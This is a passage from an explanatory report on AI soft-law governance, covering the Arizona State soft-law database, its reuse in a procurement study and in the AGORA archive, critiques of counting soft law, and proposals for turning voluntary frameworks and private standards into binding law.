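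Anthropic's policy is the most instructive case for the theory behind Soft Law 2.0. It named thresholds, required safeguards and promised a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Stelling and colleagues also gave the company their highest score for having an executive in charge of risk. In February 2026 the company dropped the core commitment to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The policy had more of the levers and roles in Gutierrez and Marchant's grid than most programs did, but the company no longer had enough incentive to keep its commitment to pause.

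## How the database was received and reused

### Publication and press coverage

Gutierrez and Marchant posted their report in May 2021 on SSRN, where scholars share papers without peer review. They announced the database in their Brookings article on 27 May and described it again in *Soft law 2.0*, neither of which is a peer-reviewed publication.

Part of the wider project went through peer review. In December 2021, two journals of the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, published special issues on AI soft law. According to the editorial by Gutierrez and colleagues, contributors presented early versions of their articles at a workshop, some of the articles then went to reviewers, and fewer were published. One of those published was Gutierrez's article on enforcement, in an issue that he and Marchant co-edited. Reviewers therefore probably examined the enforcement results, but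 there is no sign that anyone peer-reviewed the coding of the whole database.

Early coverage was favorable. The AI scientist Lance Eliot recommended the database to lawyers within a week or so of its launch, in *An amazing treasure trove of soft law about AI* (2021), a column for the legal newspaper the Daily Journal. The Carnegie Council interview followed in July.

Tech Monitor accepted the database's counts and asked whether soft law would become hard law. Angela Daly, a technology lawyer at Strathclyde University, told the magazine that existing laws on data protection and consumer rights might already cover many of AI's harms. Gutierrez made a similar point about the United States, citing studies in which about 88% of the legal gaps that AI creates only required existing rules to be clarified or amended, and about 12% required new law.

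### The procurement study

Gutierrez himself made the fullest reuse of the data. By 2022 he had moved to the Future of Life Institute, and he wrote an essay for The Regulatory Review on how soft law treats procurement by governments and other organisations.

The team compiled a separate spreadsheet of 86 relevant statements from the 44 programs that use the word "procurement". Gutierrez does not explain why the statements outnumber the 84 mentions of the word, but a single passage could contain two pieces of advice. Government alone made 48% of the statements, and government together with other organisations made another 40%.

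Gutierrez first coded each of the 86 statements by direction. He classified 72% (62) as internal, meaning that they guide people within the issuer's own sphere of influence, 22% (19) as external, and 6% (5) as both. Every internal statement came from a government or a government-led alliance.

This looks like the reverse of the database as a whole, where 82% of the programs address outsiders. The difference arises mostly because the database counts whole programs and this count is of individual statements. For example, a national AI strategy may address a whole country but include a sentence on how ministries should buy software. The strategy would count as a program for outsiders, and the sentence as an internal statement.

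He also coded the statements by purpose. The numbers of statements in this table are inferred from his percentages:

| Purpose | Share | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving processes | 66% | 57 | The UK government and the World Economic Forum advise agencies to keep testing an AI tool after they buy it |
| Creating soft law | 30% | 26 | A New York City task force proposes best practices for buying automated decision systems |
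| Protecting rights | 27% | 23 | The Council of Europe urges countries to buy systems that give people more equal access to their rights |
| Speeding up technology | 17% | 15 | France wants its purchases to support European industries |

The shares add up to 140% because Gutierrez gave each statement up to two purpose labels. The table has 121 labels for 86 statements, so if every statement received at least one, 35 received two.

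The British example is typical of the material. It reminds officials that "acquiring a tool that includes AI is not a one-time decision" and tells them to require open licensing terms so that an agency does not become dependent on one supplier.

Procurement matters for enforcement because a government that cannot fine a company for ignoring a guideline can still refuse to buy its products. Gutierrez argues that governments, as large customers, can use their purchases to reward responsible firms. His data show that some governments had considered this by 2019, but not that any agency changed what it bought. Most of the procurement statements concern how to buy well, and only about a quarter concern anyone's rights. The count of 44 programs is a minimum, because a document may discuss "tenders" or "purchasing" without using the word "procurement".

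### Citing the total and using the data

Few other researchers seem to have worked with the data itself. Tournas and Bowman searched the database for their article *AI Insurance*, but they were also at Arizona State University, and the foundation that funded the database funded their article too. Hadfield and Clark took several figures from the project's report without recoding any of the data.

Papyshev and Yarime (2023), in *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, cite the report only for the fact that more than 600 soft-law documents exist. They studied national AI strategies, which the Arizona State database covers heavily, but they built a new collection from three other catalogues. They found 41 strategies, dropped seven that had no English text and three that dealt with more than AI, and coded the remaining 31. The database's cut-off date may be one reason they used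 other catalogues, because nine of the 31 strategies appeared in 2020 or 2021.

Their results still help interpret the Arizona State counts. The only subject they found in all 31 strategies was "human capital", which covers training, retraining and attracting AI specialists. This supports the suspicion that many of the database's excerpts on education and labour come from governments planning to train people.

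Papyshev and Yarime also found that strategies from European Union countries focused most on controlling AI, while those from the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland gave the private sector the leading role. This finding gives some support to Gutierrez's explanation of the differences between American and European issuers, an explanation that could not be tested using the issuer counts.

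### AGORA

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, or AGORA, is a later and more carefully documented collection. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and at Purdue University launched it in July 2024. It covers binding laws and regulations as well as standards and similar documents.

Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, do not name the Arizona State database among the earlier trackers they discuss. They divide their codes into five groups: risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and fields of application. For the incentives group, they cite a separate paper by Gutierrez on why organisations carry out AI governance programs. One of their incentive codes covers access to business opportunities, including public contracts. Gutierrez studied this same incentive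 under procurement.

| | Arizona State database | AGORA in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 634 soft-law programs | 168 fully coded documents, with 278 more in progress |
| Period | 2001 to 2019 | Largely 2021 onwards, with continuous additions |
| Labels | 14 variables, 15 themes, 78 sub-themes | 77 codes |
| Where subject labels apply | Passages | Whole documents |
| Check on coding | No agreement score in the Brookings article or *Soft law 2.0* | A second annotator reviews each document, and the team published agreement scores |

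To test the coding, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders agree completely. The overall score was 0.83, which is good, but scores for individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1. So even trained annotators with written definitions and a reviewer can disagree a good deal about some labels. Coders would very likely disagree about some of the Arizona State themes too.

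In AGORA, a single person decides whether a document "directly and substantively" addresses AI, which leaves as much to judgement as Gutierrez and Marchant's test did. Of the 168 documents coded by July 2024, 140 were American federal laws or regulations, or sections of them, so someone studying voluntary codes across many countries would still have found far more in the older database.

AGORA's main advantage is that people maintain it. CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool* reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University has since joined the work. Catalogues of soft law have been harder to maintain. According to the *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, a personal website that lists such tools, AlgorithmWatch's inventory reached more than 160 guidelines before going dormant in 2024. The website still lists voluntary commitments as one of the gaps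 in coverage.

### Rochel's objection to a single count

Rochel (2022) argues in *Learning from the Ethics of AI* that what belongs in a database of soft law depends on one's view of international law, particularly on how "legal" a document has to be to count as soft law. Better coding would not settle that question.

He worked through 41 ethical guidelines, starting from the collection compiled by Fjeld and colleagues. For each one he considered who had issued it and what legal effects it could have. He identified four types: soft law from states and international organisations, documents that matter because of the process behind them, documents that draw on expertise, and standards that carry weight because people follow them in practice.

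A lawyer who thinks that only states and the bodies they form can make law, even soft law, would accept the first type and perhaps no others. Gutierrez and Marchant's broader definition includes all four. Under the stricter view, their database would keep the 36% of programs that government issued alone and exclude Google's principles. Whether to keep programs from alliances that include governments would be debatable.

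Rochel also suspects that some issuers call their ethics documents "soft law" to make them sound weightier. He points out that one guideline can contain many separate norms. The European Union's 41-page *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* could count as one item in a dataset or as dozens.

The count of 634 programs is still useful for judging how many organisations have published expectations about AI, but it is a poor measure of how much of that output has any legal force.

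### What the 2019 cut-off leaves out

The database ends almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it contains nothing written in response to the chatbots that now dominate discussion of AI policy. It also predates most binding AI law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes governments shifting their attention from soft law to hard law, with the European Union's AI Act as the main example, although the United Kingdom's framework still had no legally binding requirements.

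Governments have also continued to write soft law, recently including an American order on the most capable models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

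Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, calls the order "a textbook example of soft law", but the order binds the agencies, and the framework they produce is soft law for the developers. The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Gutierrez and Marchant's coders would have struggled to record much about the framework, because outsiders cannot label its themes or look for an enforcement mechanism without the text.

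An updated database could at least record that such programs exist, but no new edition seems to have appeared. The Charles Koch Foundation's second grant ran until August 2024, and Arizona State University marks that phase as finished but lists no publications or data from it. The university's page is brief, however, and could easily omit something. Marchant's 2024 dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards, from the same period, may be the closest thing to an update, but it covers only one of the seven types of program.

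It is also unclear whether the original database is still online. Tournas and Bowman consulted it on the law school's website in November 2021. The procurement spreadsheet is still available. On its cover sheet, Gutierrez and Marchant call their data "a snapshot" of the programs they found from 2001 to 2019, so it is best used today as a record of that period.

### From voluntary framework to law

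Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, wants the voluntary review of frontier models to be the first step toward binding law. Liu compares two earlier programs to show when voluntary measures lead to binding ones.

The successful case is the Cybersecurity Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017 a presidential order required agencies to use it, and agencies that did badly risked their technology budgets. Government contractors followed. Ohio, Utah and several other states then gave companies a defence against data breach lawsuits if their security programs met the framework or a similar standard.

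The failed example is the Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. In 2015 the administration drafted a statute to make its voluntary principles enforceable, but industry thought the draft too strict, consumer groups thought it too weak, and nobody in Congress sponsored it.

Liu thinks the outcomes differed because the government could use budgets and contracts as leverage in the first case but had nothing comparable over companies such as Facebook in the second. She also thinks federal purchases of AI now offer the same leverage. Two cases chosen for their outcomes can't establish a rule, and the Cybersecurity Framework is still voluntary for most private infrastructure companies. But her explanation fits Gutierrez's case studies, in which organisations followed soft law when they had a reason to.

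### Marchant's liability shields

Marchant has since moved in a similar direction, though he looks to courts rather than contracts as the source of pressure. In earlier work he noted that a company could face legal trouble for falling below an industry standard. According to a summary in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, his later article on self-driving cars, *Swords and Shields*, argues that private technical standards will become the real measure of reasonable care. A manufacturer that meets the standards can cite them in its defence in court (the shield), and an injured person can cite them against a manufacturer that does not (the sword).

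Marchant and Jordan Buckwald extend the idea to AI in general in *Private Standards as Liability Shields*. They write that the federal government is not regulating AI and threatens American states that do with loss of funding or with federal rules that override their own. If the states regulated AI anyway, companies could face many conflicting requirements. They propose that states use private standards as shields against liability, much as Ohio did for data breaches.

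The shield changes Marchant's position because a state would have to create it by statute. Soft Law 2.0 proposed that journals, insurers, funders and business partners reward compliance, which they can do without a legislature's permission. Requiring a statute gives up some of the speed that made soft law attractive, but the legislature would have to act only once, and standards bodies could go on updating the technical content.

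Without a statute, courts probably would not shield companies that meet a standard from liability. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American decisions and found that courts consistently decline to treat standards as settling a case, so meeting one helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. This is a good argument for a statute if the goal is to let companies rely on standards, but it also calls for caution, because judges may have sound reasons to let an injured person argue that a standard was too weak.

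Hadfield and Clark complain that private standards bodies do not answer to voters. This problem is more serious for a standard with a liability shield than for a voluntary one, because a weak standard could then prevent people from recovering damages as well as fail to protect them.

To serve as a shield, a program would also need rules precise enough for a court to tell whether a company had followed them. Most programs in the database would not qualify, since few are standards. About half of the standards concern autonomous vehicles, the subject of *Swords and Shields*.
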